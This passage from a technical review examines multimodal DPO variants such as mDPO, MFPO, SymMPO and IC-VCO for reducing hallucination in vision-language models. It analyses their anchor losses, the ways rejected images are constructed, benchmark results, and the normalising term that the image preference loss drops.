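Because the same answer is scored under both images, the effect of a text-only rule cancels except in the normalising constants, so recognising the preferred answer by its wording no longer helps. The constants leave a small loophole. A text-only rule that favoured answers typical of damaged images, such as "the picture is blurry", would lower the preferred answer's probability mainly under the rejected image.

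In the earlier numerical example, the model learned to raise the preferred answer's log-ratio by 10 regardless of the image. With $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit reward is 1 under both images, so the image margin is 0 and the image loss stays at its initial value of 0.693. The same model's text loss had fallen to 0.127.

The image loss also has its own gradient weight, $\sigma(-M_{\text{image}})$. In this example it is still 0.5, although the text pair's weight has dropped to 0.12, so training continues to push the model to use the image even after it has learned a shortcut.

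Many later methods adopted the formula. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists it among the standard losses, and *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from it. In OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues use GPT-4V's labels to weight the answer's tokens by sentence, so that the loss can concentrate on sentences where the model misread the image.

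### Lowering the loss the wrong way

The image loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so very different changes in the model can lower it equally. Log-ratios of +14 under the true image and −6 under the rejected image give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127, and so do log-ratios of −5 and −25. But in the second case, the right answer has become about 150 times less likely under the true image.

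Standard DPO has the same weakness, in that the margin can grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained text-only models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

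*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers lose probability on test data as well as on training examples. Wang and colleagues often saw the same drop when they applied DPO to vision-language models.

Razin and colleagues trace the drop to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Their theory covers two answers to one prompt, but a similar argument applies to one answer under two images. Let $u$ be the gradient of the answer's log-probability under the true image and $v$ the gradient under the rejected image. A small, plain gradient step on the image loss changes the answer's log-probability under the true image in proportion to

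$$\|u\|^2 - u \cdot v$$

If the images look alike, $u$ and $v$ probably point in similar directions. If $v$ is also sufficiently longer than $u$, the expression is negative and the right answer loses probability under the true image. This could easily happen, because gradients tend to be larger for less probable answers, and a caption about a phone should be less probable when the phone is missing.

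A short answer's log-ratio also has little room to rise. No probability can exceed one, so the log-ratio can't exceed $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)$. If the reference model gives the answer "yellow" a probability of 0.5, its log-ratio can rise by at most 0.69. A margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the log-ratios, so almost all of it must come from making "yellow" less likely under the rejected image. Only a longer answer, which starts with a much lower probability, can have its log-ratio rise by 14.

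### The anchor loss

To stop the preferred answer from losing probability, the objective needs a term that depends on that answer's own reward instead of on a difference. Wang and colleagues add

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \delta\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the anchor, a fixed reward. One can read this as a Bradley-Terry comparison between the preferred answer and an imaginary opponent whose reward is always $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, the value that Wang and colleagues use, the loss drops below 0.693 only if the answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model.

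The table gives both losses for several possible outcomes of training, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the anchor at 0.

| Log-ratio, true image | Log-ratio, rejected image | Image margin | Image loss | Anchor loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| +10 | +10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 1.006 |
| +14 | −6 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.220 | 0.347 |
| 0 | −20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.820 |
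| −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.974 | 1.101 |

The anchor loss is 0.22 for the model that gained 14 and 0.97 for the model that lost 5, so the two are no longer equally good. The anchor also pushes the log-ratio of −5 up about three times as strongly as the log-ratio of +14, with gradient weights of 0.62 and 0.20.

But the anchor only adds a penalty, and even the outcome with −5 and −25 has a lower sum than no training. The outcome with 0 and −20 is perhaps the more realistic worry, because the model has learned nothing about the true image and has only stopped giving the answer when the image is damaged. The anchor loss can also fall because of wording alone, as in the row with +10 under both images.

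Jiang and colleagues call this term a "margin loss" and say that a larger anchor enforces more separation between chosen and rejected responses. The formula contains no rejected response, so any such effect must be indirect. The term's gradient is that of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a weight that shrinks as their reward grows. Razin and colleagues added a fine-tuning term in their refusal experiments and found it less effective than removing the training pairs whose responses were most similar.

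*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead protects the model's performance on the degraded input, which here is an image without its helpful caption. The method compares the reward margin between two answers with and without the caption. One loss term raises the margin with the caption above the margin without it. The model could satisfy this term simply by getting worse on the input without the caption, so the method also applies DPO to that input.

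The contrast alone didn't reduce hallucination on Object HalBench. The response-level rate stayed at 5.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and rose from 2.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller and newer model. With the guard added, the rates were 4.8% and 1.6%. This is modest evidence, since one percentage point is only about three answers over 300 images. The guard may also be hard to transfer to image pairs. The preferred answer is still correct when the caption is removed, because the image remains, but a damaged image may no longer support that answer.

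Three teams have removed the anchor loss from their methods. Unlike the other two methods, Liu and colleagues' SymMPO uses pairs of answers for each of two similar images and anchors the preferred answer for both.

| Method and model | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO, Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| Without the anchor | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
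| MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.69 | 49% | 13.4% |
| Without the anchor | 2.61 | 50% | 16.9% |
| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.89 | 42.7% | 19.5% |
| Without the anchor | 2.39 | 59.4% | 21.6% |

Results were better with the anchor in all nine comparisons, although several of the differences are small. The largest is in SymMPO's hallucination rate, which was nearly 17 points higher without the anchor, equivalent to 16 of the 96 questions. However, the same model's score on MMStar, the test of general ability, improved from 34.8 to 36.2 without the anchor.

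Wang and colleagues also tried anchoring the rejected answer with a term that pushes its reward below zero. This left the MMHal-Bench score almost unchanged (2.98 instead of 2.96) and raised response-level CHAIR from 27.0% to 29.3%. When they added another term to push the preferred answer's reward below zero under the rejected image, the MMHal-Bench score fell to 2.85 and CHAIR rose to 34.7%. They suggest that extra anchors complicate training. It may also be that much of the preferred answer is still true of the damaged image, so this last term penalizes correct statements.

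### The combined objective

mDPO and MFPO add the three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

Two models can have the same standard DPO loss even if only one has learned to use the image. For example, a model that has learned from wording might have log-ratios of +10 for the preferred answer and −10 for the rejected answer under either image. A model that has learned to use the image might have a log-ratio for the preferred answer of +14 under the true image and −6 under the rejected image, and a log-ratio for the rejected answer of −6 under the true image.

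| Model | Text loss | Image loss | Anchor loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.079 |
| Learned from wording | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 1.133 |
| Learned to use the image | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.220 | 0.474 |

Under the combined objective, the model that learned from wording could still more than halve its loss by using the image. But it would still learn the wording cues, because the text loss rewards them.

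### Weights, anchor values and the order of training

Jiang and colleagues varied several settings of MFPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the default row, all three losses have equal weight, the anchor is 0 and training goes from easy examples to hard ones. Each of the other rows changes one setting.

| Setting | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR |
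|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.69 | 49% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Text loss × 5 | 2.59 | 55% | 15.6% | 8.2% |
| Image loss × 5 | 2.66 | 50% | 13.9% | 6.9% |
| Anchor loss × 5 | 2.62 | 52% | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Anchor at 0.2 | 2.58 | 50% | 15.7% | 7.1% |
| Anchor at 0.4 | 2.63 | 52% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| All data at once | 2.53 | 53% | 16.0% | 8.0% |

Among the weightings, equal weights did best and extra weight on the text loss did worst on all four measures. This is expected if text preferences crowd out the image, but the evidence is weak. The scores of 2.59 and 2.69 differ by half the standard error of either. Multiplying the image loss by five made almost no difference, so the results don't show that equal weights are special. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test giving any one loss less weight than the other two.

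The results for the anchor value are harder to believe. Raising the anchor from 0 to 0.4 increases the gradient weight of the anchor loss at the start of training only from 0.50 to 0.60. Yet response-level CHAIR rose from 13.4% to 16.0%, most of the way to the 16.9% measured without the anchor loss. With the anchor at 0.2, the MMHal-Bench score was lower than without the anchor loss (2.58 against 2.61). Such a small change in weight seems unlikely to undo most of the benefit, and the standard error for a rate near 15% over 300 images is about two percentage points, so these differences may largely reflect chance.

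Ko and colleagues found that their results were more sensitive to the weights, at least for low weights. For Qwen2-VL-2B, raising the weight of the contrast term from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered response-level hallucination from 4.1% to 1.6%. They chose their weights on Object HalBench and reported their main results on the same benchmark, which probably makes those results look somewhat better than they would on fresh data.

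The last setting concerns the order of training. Jiang and colleagues compute an entropy for each training example,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th predicted token. They sort the examples by $H$, split them into easy, medium and hard groups, and train on the groups in that order. Compared with training on everything at once, this lowered response-level CHAIR from 16.0% to 13.4%. They also report a steadier fall in the training loss, but the loss curves are hard to compare because the two schedules use different examples at any given moment.

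Jiang and colleagues call $H$ "semantic entropy", a term that usually refers to how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Their formula instead adds a positive amount for every token, so longer answers tend to count as harder. A token with a probability of 0.37 adds about 0.37, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.05, so an answer full of very unlikely words can count as easy. If the ordering helps, it may be partly because the model trains on short answers first. Comparing it with an ordering by length would test this.

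The ordering accounts for little of MFPO's advantage over mDPO. When Jiang and colleagues trained mDPO on the same text pairs, its response-level CHAIR was 29.3%, compared with 16.0% for MFPO without the ordering.

### Three meanings of "modality-fair"

"Modality-fair" can mean that the losses have equal weights, that the reward margins for text and image are similar, or that the model's answers change when the relevant content of the image changes. Only the third describes how the model responds to a new image, and the first two don't guarantee it.

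The two losses can have unequal influence even when their weights are equal. Suppose the rejected images are easy to recognize and the image margin quickly reaches 4, while the text margin is still 1. The image loss's gradient is then scaled by 0.018 and the text loss's by 0.27, about fifteen times as much. Jiang and colleagues suspect that something like this happens with crudely damaged images, which a model may learn to recognize within a few training steps.

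The number of tokens also affects how much each loss contributes to training. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) uses a weighted sum of two DPO losses to train models that both answer questions about images and generate images. The gradients of the two losses differ greatly in size, mainly because an image and a text answer consist of different numbers of tokens. mDPO scores the same answer under both images, so this exact imbalance doesn't arise, but a loss's effect on training still depends on the size of its gradient as well as its weight.

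Jiang and colleagues aim for something closer to similar margins. They compared training on text pairs alone, on text pairs plus randomly cropped images, and on text pairs plus images damaged only in key regions. At each step, the text and image rewards became larger and more alike, and hallucination decreased. This fits their view that balance makes a model more trustworthy, but they tested only three conditions, so the balance could also be a by-product of better training images.

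A model can have a large image margin and still ignore the image when it answers. If the rejected images are noisy, the model can learn to give "yellow" a low probability whenever the image is noisy. It would then have a large image margin on photographs of yellow bananas, but it could still call a green banana yellow in a clean photograph.

On long answers, a model can reach a large margin with hardly any change in behaviour. A margin of 2 requires a log-probability gap of 20. Over an answer of 80 tokens, that averages 0.25 per token. If the gap is spread evenly, each token's probability under the true image rises by a factor of about 1.28 relative to its probability under the rejected image. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and the next has 0.2, this change won't alter which one the model writes.

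*Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) uses "modality imbalance" in the behavioural sense, to mean that language priors outweigh the image when a model reasons. Measuring this behaviour requires comparing competing answers as the input changes. Ko and colleagues do so with "contextual preference gain". They take the margin between a preferred and a rejected answer given the full input, and subtract the same margin given a degraded input. The gain was close to zero for standard DPO and two of its variants, and models with a higher gain hallucinated less. However, they degraded the input by removing the caption and keeping the image, so the result shows that the models make little use of helpful text and only suggests that the same is true of images.

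A model can follow image and text equally often on average while strongly favouring one of them in each case. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gives a model conflicting evidence in an image and in text, and measures which one its answers follow. Before preference training, the rate of following the image minus the rate of following the text was −68.9% when the image came first and +68.5% when the text came first. These average to almost zero, although the model strongly favoured whichever evidence came last. After standard DPO on 1,834 pairs, the model followed misleading images less often overall. Its preference for the image weakened slightly when the text came first, but its preference for the text grew stronger when the image came first.

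## How the rejected image is made

The image preference loss treats the rejected image as a worse match for the answer but does not specify how the two images should differ. If they differ too much, the model can tell them apart by noise, style or background without checking the detail the answer describes. If they are too similar, the answer may still be true of the rejected image, in which case the pair is mislabeled and training makes a correct statement less likely. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a "hard negative", an image that lacks some of the relevant information but still shares features with the original.

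A negative is harder the more the model has to learn to widen the image margin. If the rejected image is a black square, the model only has to recognise that it is black, and after that the pair has little effect on training.

The choice of rejected image also determines whether training changes what the model writes. Given a photograph of an empty beach, a model would almost never write "A woman is talking on a cell phone", so making that sentence less likely has almost no effect on its answers. Given the original photograph with the phone painted out, the model might well write the sentence because the woman's raised hand suggests a phone, so making it less likely corrects a likely error.

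Similar images also focus the training on the words that fit only one of the images. The gradient of the image loss depends on the difference between the answer's gradients under the two images. For words that fit both images, such as "a woman", these gradients should largely cancel, which leaves most of the signal on "cell phone". But similar images probably also increase the risk that the right answer loses probability under the true image, so the anchor loss matters more.

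### Random images, black images and crops

The simplest method pairs the answer with a random image from the dataset. The answer will almost certainly be false for that image, and a real photograph shows no signs of editing, but the model only has to detect that the scene doesn't match the answer. A black image removes all visual information and is even easier to recognise. A crop keeps part of the original scene, but a random crop may not remove what the answer mentions.

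Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of rejected image when training Bunny-v1.0-3B with mDPO. One kind was made by applying the random changes used in MoCo v2, an earlier method for training image encoders. The first row shows their run without the image loss.

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
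| None | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% | 7.1% |
| Random image | 2.81 | 46% | 40.7% | 6.6% |
| MoCo v2 changes | 2.82 | 44% | 32.3% | 5.9% |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 42% | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 4.6% |

With random images as the rejected images, response-level CHAIR was the same as with no image loss, although the MMHal-Bench score improved. This fits the idea that matching an answer to the general scene does little to improve the details of a long description. The MoCo v2 changes have the opposite weakness, because they are meant to produce different views of the same content, so the answer often remains true of the altered image.

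The smaller crop setting did best or tied for best on every measure, but it isn't clear what the percentages mean. Wang and colleagues describe "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean removing up to a fifth of the image or keeping only that much. They also say that the rejected image has parts erased, which suggests the first reading, and that it contains insufficient visual information, which fits the second better. The better crop is the one closer to the original under the first reading, but the more drastic one under the second. The two settings also differ by 6.7 points, a little under two standard errors, so their order is less certain than the advantage of either over random images on descriptions.

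### Noise over the whole image or over key regions

Jiang and colleagues damage images with diffusion noise, which mixes an image region $R$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$m' = \sqrt{a_t}\,R + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The value $a_t$ falls as the number of noise steps $t$ grows, so more steps leave less of the original image. They got the best results at 500 steps when adding noise to the whole image. They argue that less noise changes the image too little to provide a useful reward, while more noise makes the rejected image too easy to recognise.

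MFPO instead restricts the noise to regions that matter for the preferred answer. It first builds a graph whose nodes are words in the text. The connection between two words is stronger if they appear close together or have similar meanings. For words $i$ and $j$ at positions $l_i$ and $l_j$, the basic weight is

$$\mu_{ij} = \sum_{l_i,\,l_j} \frac{1}{1+|l_i-l_j|^{\varphi}} + \gamma \cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)$$

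where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector that represents word $i$, and $\varphi$ and $\gamma$ are settings. After further adjustments for context and position, which give final weights $\omega_{ij}$, an algorithm modelled on Google's PageRank scores each word:

$$r_i = (1-\alpha) + \alpha \sum_j \frac{\omega_{ij}}{\sum_k \omega_{jk}}\, r_j$$

A word scores highly if it is strongly connected to other high-scoring words. A modified version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which traces the outlines of objects, then finds the image regions for the top keywords, and MFPO adds noise to those regions. If SAM finds no region, MFPO adds noise to the whole image.

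Jiang and colleagues checked 100 samples of each step by hand. The keywords named important objects in 86% of cases, and SAM found the right region in over 90%. If errors in the two steps are independent, both succeed for roughly 77% of images. A wrong keyword still adds noise to the image, but the noise may not cover anything the preferred answer depends on. The keyword score also uses only the text, so it can't reflect which visual detail separates the preferred answer from the rejected one.

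Neither check shows whether the answer has stopped fitting the image. When noise covers the phone, the woman's posture still suggests a call, and a patch of noise in the outline of a banana still suggests a banana. The model can also recognize rejected images by the noise itself, since it appears only in them. Confining the noise to a small region makes the rejected image more similar to the original but doesn't remove this shortcut.

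Jiang and colleagues tested different noise patterns on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first row again gives the run without the image loss.

| Noise in the rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejected image | 2.46 | 53% | 21.9% | 10.9% |
| Whole image | 2.56 | 56% | 21.7% | 10.3% |
| Random regions, 20% of the image | 2.45 | 52% | 16.5% | 8.5% |
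| Key regions | 2.69 | 49% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

Adding noise to the whole image barely improved response-level CHAIR, which suggests that an image loss achieves little if the rejected images are too crude. Limiting the noise to random regions improved the score by a further 5.2 points, and choosing the regions by keyword improved it by another 3.1. The 3.1-point gain is about the size of the standard error of the difference, so the case for using the keyword graph and the segmentation model is fairly weak. All of these results come from one team and one model, and repeating the comparison with several training runs could easily change the gaps.

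### Similar photographs and synthetic images

Using real photographs as rejected images avoids visible damage. For SymMPO, Liu and colleagues represent every image in their dataset as a vector with CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. They then pair each image with its nearest neighbour, the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity. SymMPO's answer pairs also require a preferred answer for the neighbour, so they write one.

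An image's nearest neighbour in a dataset of about 21,000 images may still be quite different from it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the neighbour of a green forest with layered rocks is an autumn forest with a fallen log, so almost every detail of a long description would change. In another, both photographs show people sharing a meal, and the question is how they know each other. "They are family" could be true of both, so a preference pair using that short answer would wrongly label one image as rejected. Only the longer answers, which mention the number of people and the colours of the chairs, clearly distinguish the images.

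A text-to-image model can instead generate a new image from a description. Liu and colleagues tried this with captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for the original images. This can fail in two ways. The caption may preserve what the preferred answer says, so that the answer still fits the new image. The generator also has to fill in everything the caption leaves out, including the background, lighting and style.

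*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the second problem. It divides an image into the detail that matters for the preference, the rest of the scene, and overall factors such as style and lighting. An ideal rejected image would change only the detail. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that solves a task, so if style also differs, a model can rely on style and ignore the detail.

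### Targeted edits

Deng and colleagues built a dataset on this principle for their method, IC-VCO, starting with SymMPO's images and answers. The vision-language model QwenVL-Plus looks for a specific false detail in the rejected answer and writes an instruction to make it true in the image. If it finds no suitable detail, it writes an instruction to make something in the preferred answer false. An image-editing model carries out the instruction after the image is padded to keep the edit from distorting its shape. QwenVL-Plus then rewrites the preferred answer to match the edited image, changing as few words as possible, and checks the result.

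The dataset has 19,453 samples from 21,400 attempted edits, a success rate of 91%. Most edits change an attribute (10,632) or whether an object is present (7,993), and only 828 change a relation such as position. The edited images have an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 to their originals, compared with 72.88 for synthetic images. Each edit takes 14 seconds on one H20 graphics processor, so all 21,400 would take about 83 hours, not counting the calls to QwenVL-Plus.

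Editing the image to make a false detail true doesn't always make the original preferred answer wrong, although Deng and colleagues say it does. In the example of the woman with the phone, the false detail is a bench. If the editor adds a bench, "A woman is talking on a cell phone" becomes less complete but is still true. Deng and colleagues' final check covers whether the edit worked and whether the new answer fits the edited image, but not whether the old answer has become false.

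Researchers compared edited with synthetic images by training two 7-billion-parameter models with several methods on each dataset. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks, and higher is better.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
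| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO, without its separate text loss | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

With two further methods included, the gains for earlier methods range from 0.08 to 1.23 points. Every method improved on both models, but the comparison changes the answers as well as the images. The edited dataset's rewritten answers differ in only a few words, and the dataset marks those words so that training can concentrate on them. When Deng and colleagues removed the marking from IC-VCO, its score on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave fell from 63.35 to 63.10. This 0.25-point drop is about half of its gain over synthetic images.

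Standard DPO never scores one answer under two images, yet it gained 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision, twice as much as mDPO. This also shows that at least some of the benefit comes from better text pairs.

The averages also combine larger gains and losses. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, AMBER scores for whether objects exist rose by between 2.3 and 6.4 points across all methods. Scores for relations fell for every method, with IC-VCO's dropping from 75.56 to 70.47. Deng and colleagues suggest that IC-VCO's mixed results on relations may be due to the shortage of relation edits. They mention earlier work that uses a simpler method for left and right, flipping the image horizontally. This makes "the cup is left of the plate" false without an editing model, but it doesn't work for colours or missing objects.

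Deng and colleagues found that models ranked the edited training pairs correctly less often than the synthetic ones, and they take this as evidence that edited images are harder negatives. That is plausible, but wrong labels would also lower accuracy.

Edited images can still contain faint traces of the editing model, and the model being trained could learn to lower the probability of any answer when those traces are present. Using each pair in both directions reduces this risk. The original answer should be more likely under the original image, and the rewritten answer more likely under the edited one, so lowering the probability of both answers on edited images helps with the first comparison but hurts with the second. mDPO and MFPO lack this protection because they use the altered image only as the rejected one.

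### Images that trigger the language prior

An edited image is most useful if the model would make a mistake on it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, select images on this basis. They use an object detector to find an object in a photograph and mask it, repeating this until the detector no longer finds it. The model being trained then writes ten descriptions of the masked image. If at least five mention the missing object, the researchers keep the image as a "hallucination-inducing image". Typical cases are a boat missing from a waterfront or a train missing from a railway.

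Their main method uses the masked images as inputs, not as rejected images. It runs DPO on text pairs, training the model to prefer an accurate sentence over one that names the missing object. Repeated masking worked better than a single pass, which often left part of the object visible. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, response-level CHAIR was 4.0% with repeated masking and 9.2% with a single pass.

In a separate experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues used the masked images as rejected images and the unmasked photographs as preferred ones. They added these pairs to the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method that trains on text pairs. Response-level CHAIR fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, while scores on four tests of general ability fell slightly. On their own benchmark of masked images, the share of descriptions that named the missing object fell from 38.8% to 8.6%.

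A model could do well on that benchmark partly by recognising masks and saying less about them. The CHAIR result is more convincing here because its test images have no masks. But the added pairs also increased the training data, and the experiment has no control that adds the same number of ordinary crops or noisy images.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also point out a problem that remains even when the mask is precise. A long answer may describe ten things, nine of which are still visible after the edit. The image loss scores the whole answer, so it can lower the probability of the nine statements that are still true along with the one the edit made false. They expect this to make models more cautious and brief.

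### Several rejected images at once

A single rejected image shows only one way for an answer to be wrong. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* gives the example of an apple: if the rejected image differs only in colour, the model may learn about colour and still confuse an apple with a pear. The method, MISP-DPO, therefore compares the true image with three rejected images. Let $a_i$ be the answer's implicit reward under rejected image $i$ minus its implicit reward under the true image. The modelled probability that the true image wins against all $N$ rejected images is

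$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a_i}}$$

With three rejected images, this probability is 25% at the start of training. Each rejected image's share of the gradient is proportional to $e^{a_i}$, so images that the model already separates well from the true one soon contribute little. If the margins are 4, 4 and 1, the third image's share is 91%.

MISP-DPO takes its rejected images from COCO photographs. It encodes each image-question pair with CLIP, then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a small number of active features, to analyse how each candidate differs from the true image. It favours candidates whose differences are large or hard to reconstruct, rather than those most similar to the true image. It then favours candidates that differ from those already chosen.

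On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average relative improvement over the untrained model was 21.13% for standard DPO, 22.23% with three random images and 30.09% for MISP-DPO. Random images again added very little. The selected images in MISP-DPO did better, but more than a third of the 30.09% comes from one HallusionBench measure that doubled from a low starting point. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 32.29% with selected images and 36.46% with random ones, a difference of four answers out of 96.

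### Why the findings on cropping differ

Crops were the best rejected images in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but among the worst in one by Liu and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with both SymMPO and mDPO, using five kinds of contrasting image. Similar photographs, noisy images and synthetic images worked better than crops and black images. Liu and colleagues suggest that crops may remove things the question asks about.

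The two comparisons have few alternatives in common. Wang and colleagues found that crops did better than random images and the MoCo v2 changes, but they didn't test noise, similar photographs or synthetic images. The crop sizes also differ. Liu and colleagues keep half the width and half the height, or a quarter of the area. If Wang and colleagues' percentages refer to the area removed, Liu and colleagues' crop removes far more than either of theirs. If the percentages refer to the area kept, it falls within Wang and colleagues' 20–50% setting, which did worse than their lower-percentage setting.

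Whether a crop makes a suitable rejected image may also depend on the question. Liu and colleagues' data include questions about text in images, where a crop can remove the one sign the question is about or leave it readable. With a long description, almost any crop removes something described. The same cropping rule can therefore produce suitable rejected images for one dataset and many mislabelled or trivial pairs for another. SymMPO also needs a sensible answer for the contrasting image, which a small fragment may not support.

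Jiang and colleagues provide only indirect evidence against crops. Their mDPO run, which used crops, did much worse than MFPO on the same text pairs. But its response-level CHAIR of 29.3% is also worse than the 21.9% that MFPO reached without an image loss, so either crops increase hallucination or the two training runs differ in more than their rejected images. The first explanation seems unlikely, because adding cropped images to text pairs reduced hallucination in their earlier comparison.

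## The normalising term that does not cancel, and objectives that avoid it

Liu and colleagues, who developed SymMPO, and Deng and colleagues, who developed IC-VCO, object that the derivation of the image preference loss leaves out a normalising term. The term cancels in standard DPO because both answers share an image, but it does not cancel when the two sides of a comparison have different images. This objection applies however well the rejected image is made.

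### The dropped term

In DPO, the reward of an answer is its implicit reward, here written $\hat r$, plus a term that depends only on the input:

$$r(m,q,y) = \hat r(m,q,y) + \beta \log Z(m,q)$$

For one answer under two images, the difference in reward is

$$r(m,q,y_w) - r(m',q,y_w) = M_{\text{image}} + c, \qquad c = \beta \log \frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)}$$

The image preference loss uses $M_{\text{image}}$ and drops $c$.

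Omitting $c$ can reverse a preference. Suppose the visible margin $M_{\text{image}}$ is 0.5 and $c$ is −0.8. The loss then assigns a 62% probability to the true image being the better match, but the full difference, $M_{\text{image}} + c$, is −0.3, which gives 43%.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a $c$ of −0.8 means that $Z$ is about 3,000 times larger for the rejected image. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, so raising the reward of every answer by 0.8 is enough to increase it by that factor. An all-black image could have this advantage over an image of a crowded street, because the model can easily produce a perfect answer, "the image is black". Liu and colleagues accordingly interpret $c$ as the difference in the overall quality of the reference model's answers to the two images.

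They also work out how $c$ would affect training. They treat it as independent of the weights being trained, so including it would change the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. At a visible margin of 0.5, the gradient weight is 0.38 without the term, 0.57 if $c$ is −0.8 and 0.21 if $c$ is 0.8. Dropping the term therefore makes the gradient too small for some pairs and too large for others, but every pair still pushes the margin up. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model ends up attending too much to uninformative images and too little to complex ones, but their derivation doesn't establish this.

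### Why text preferences cannot supply it

Text preferences cannot determine $c$, even with unlimited computing power. Rafailov and colleagues proved that preferences between answers stay the same when the rewards of all answers to an input shift by the same amount. Adding $f(m,q)$ to the reward of every answer for each image $m$ and question $q$ changes $c$ by $f(m,q) - f(m',q)$, so $c$ can take any value without changing the preferences.

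The trained model's probabilities don't determine $c$ either. Inserting the reward formula into the definition of $Z$ gives

$$Z(m,q) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}\,Z(m,q) = Z(m,q)$$

which is true for every $Z$. So the "true" margin of −0.3 exists only relative to an outside standard, such as a judge who rates answers about different images on one scale.

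Setting $c$ to zero means choosing a reward scale on which $Z$ is the same for both images, so the reference model's answers have the same average $e^{r/\beta}$ for the black square as for the crowded street. Someone deciding which of two images fits a caption better has no reason to use this scale, so deriving the image preference loss from DPO requires an assumption that standard DPO doesn't.

### The loss as a comparison of likelihoods

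One reply is to give up the reward model and read the loss as a contrastive objective, which trains a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between $m$ and $m'$, shows the chosen image to the model and passes on only its answer $y$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the image was $m$ are

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid m',q)}$$

The image margin is $\beta$ times the increase in the log of these odds since training began. Raising the margin makes the answer stronger evidence of which image the model saw. This argument doesn't involve a hidden reward, so there is no normalising term $Z$ to drop.

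The reply seems right to me as far as the mathematics goes, but it gives something up.

DPO's derivation guarantees that a model that fits the preferences perfectly is also the best model for the underlying reward and KL penalty. The contrastive reading has no such guarantee, and an answer can also indicate which image it was based on in useless ways, such as by mentioning blur.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) explicitly adopt the contrastive view in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, describing the rejected image as "merely another image misaligned with a given text". However, they are concerned with shortcuts rather than $Z$.

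*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* instead tries to keep the link to rewards by proving that the image loss is an upper bound on the KL-penalized objective written as a loss. Lowering this bound limits how high the original loss can be, but the model that minimizes the bound does not necessarily minimize the original loss.

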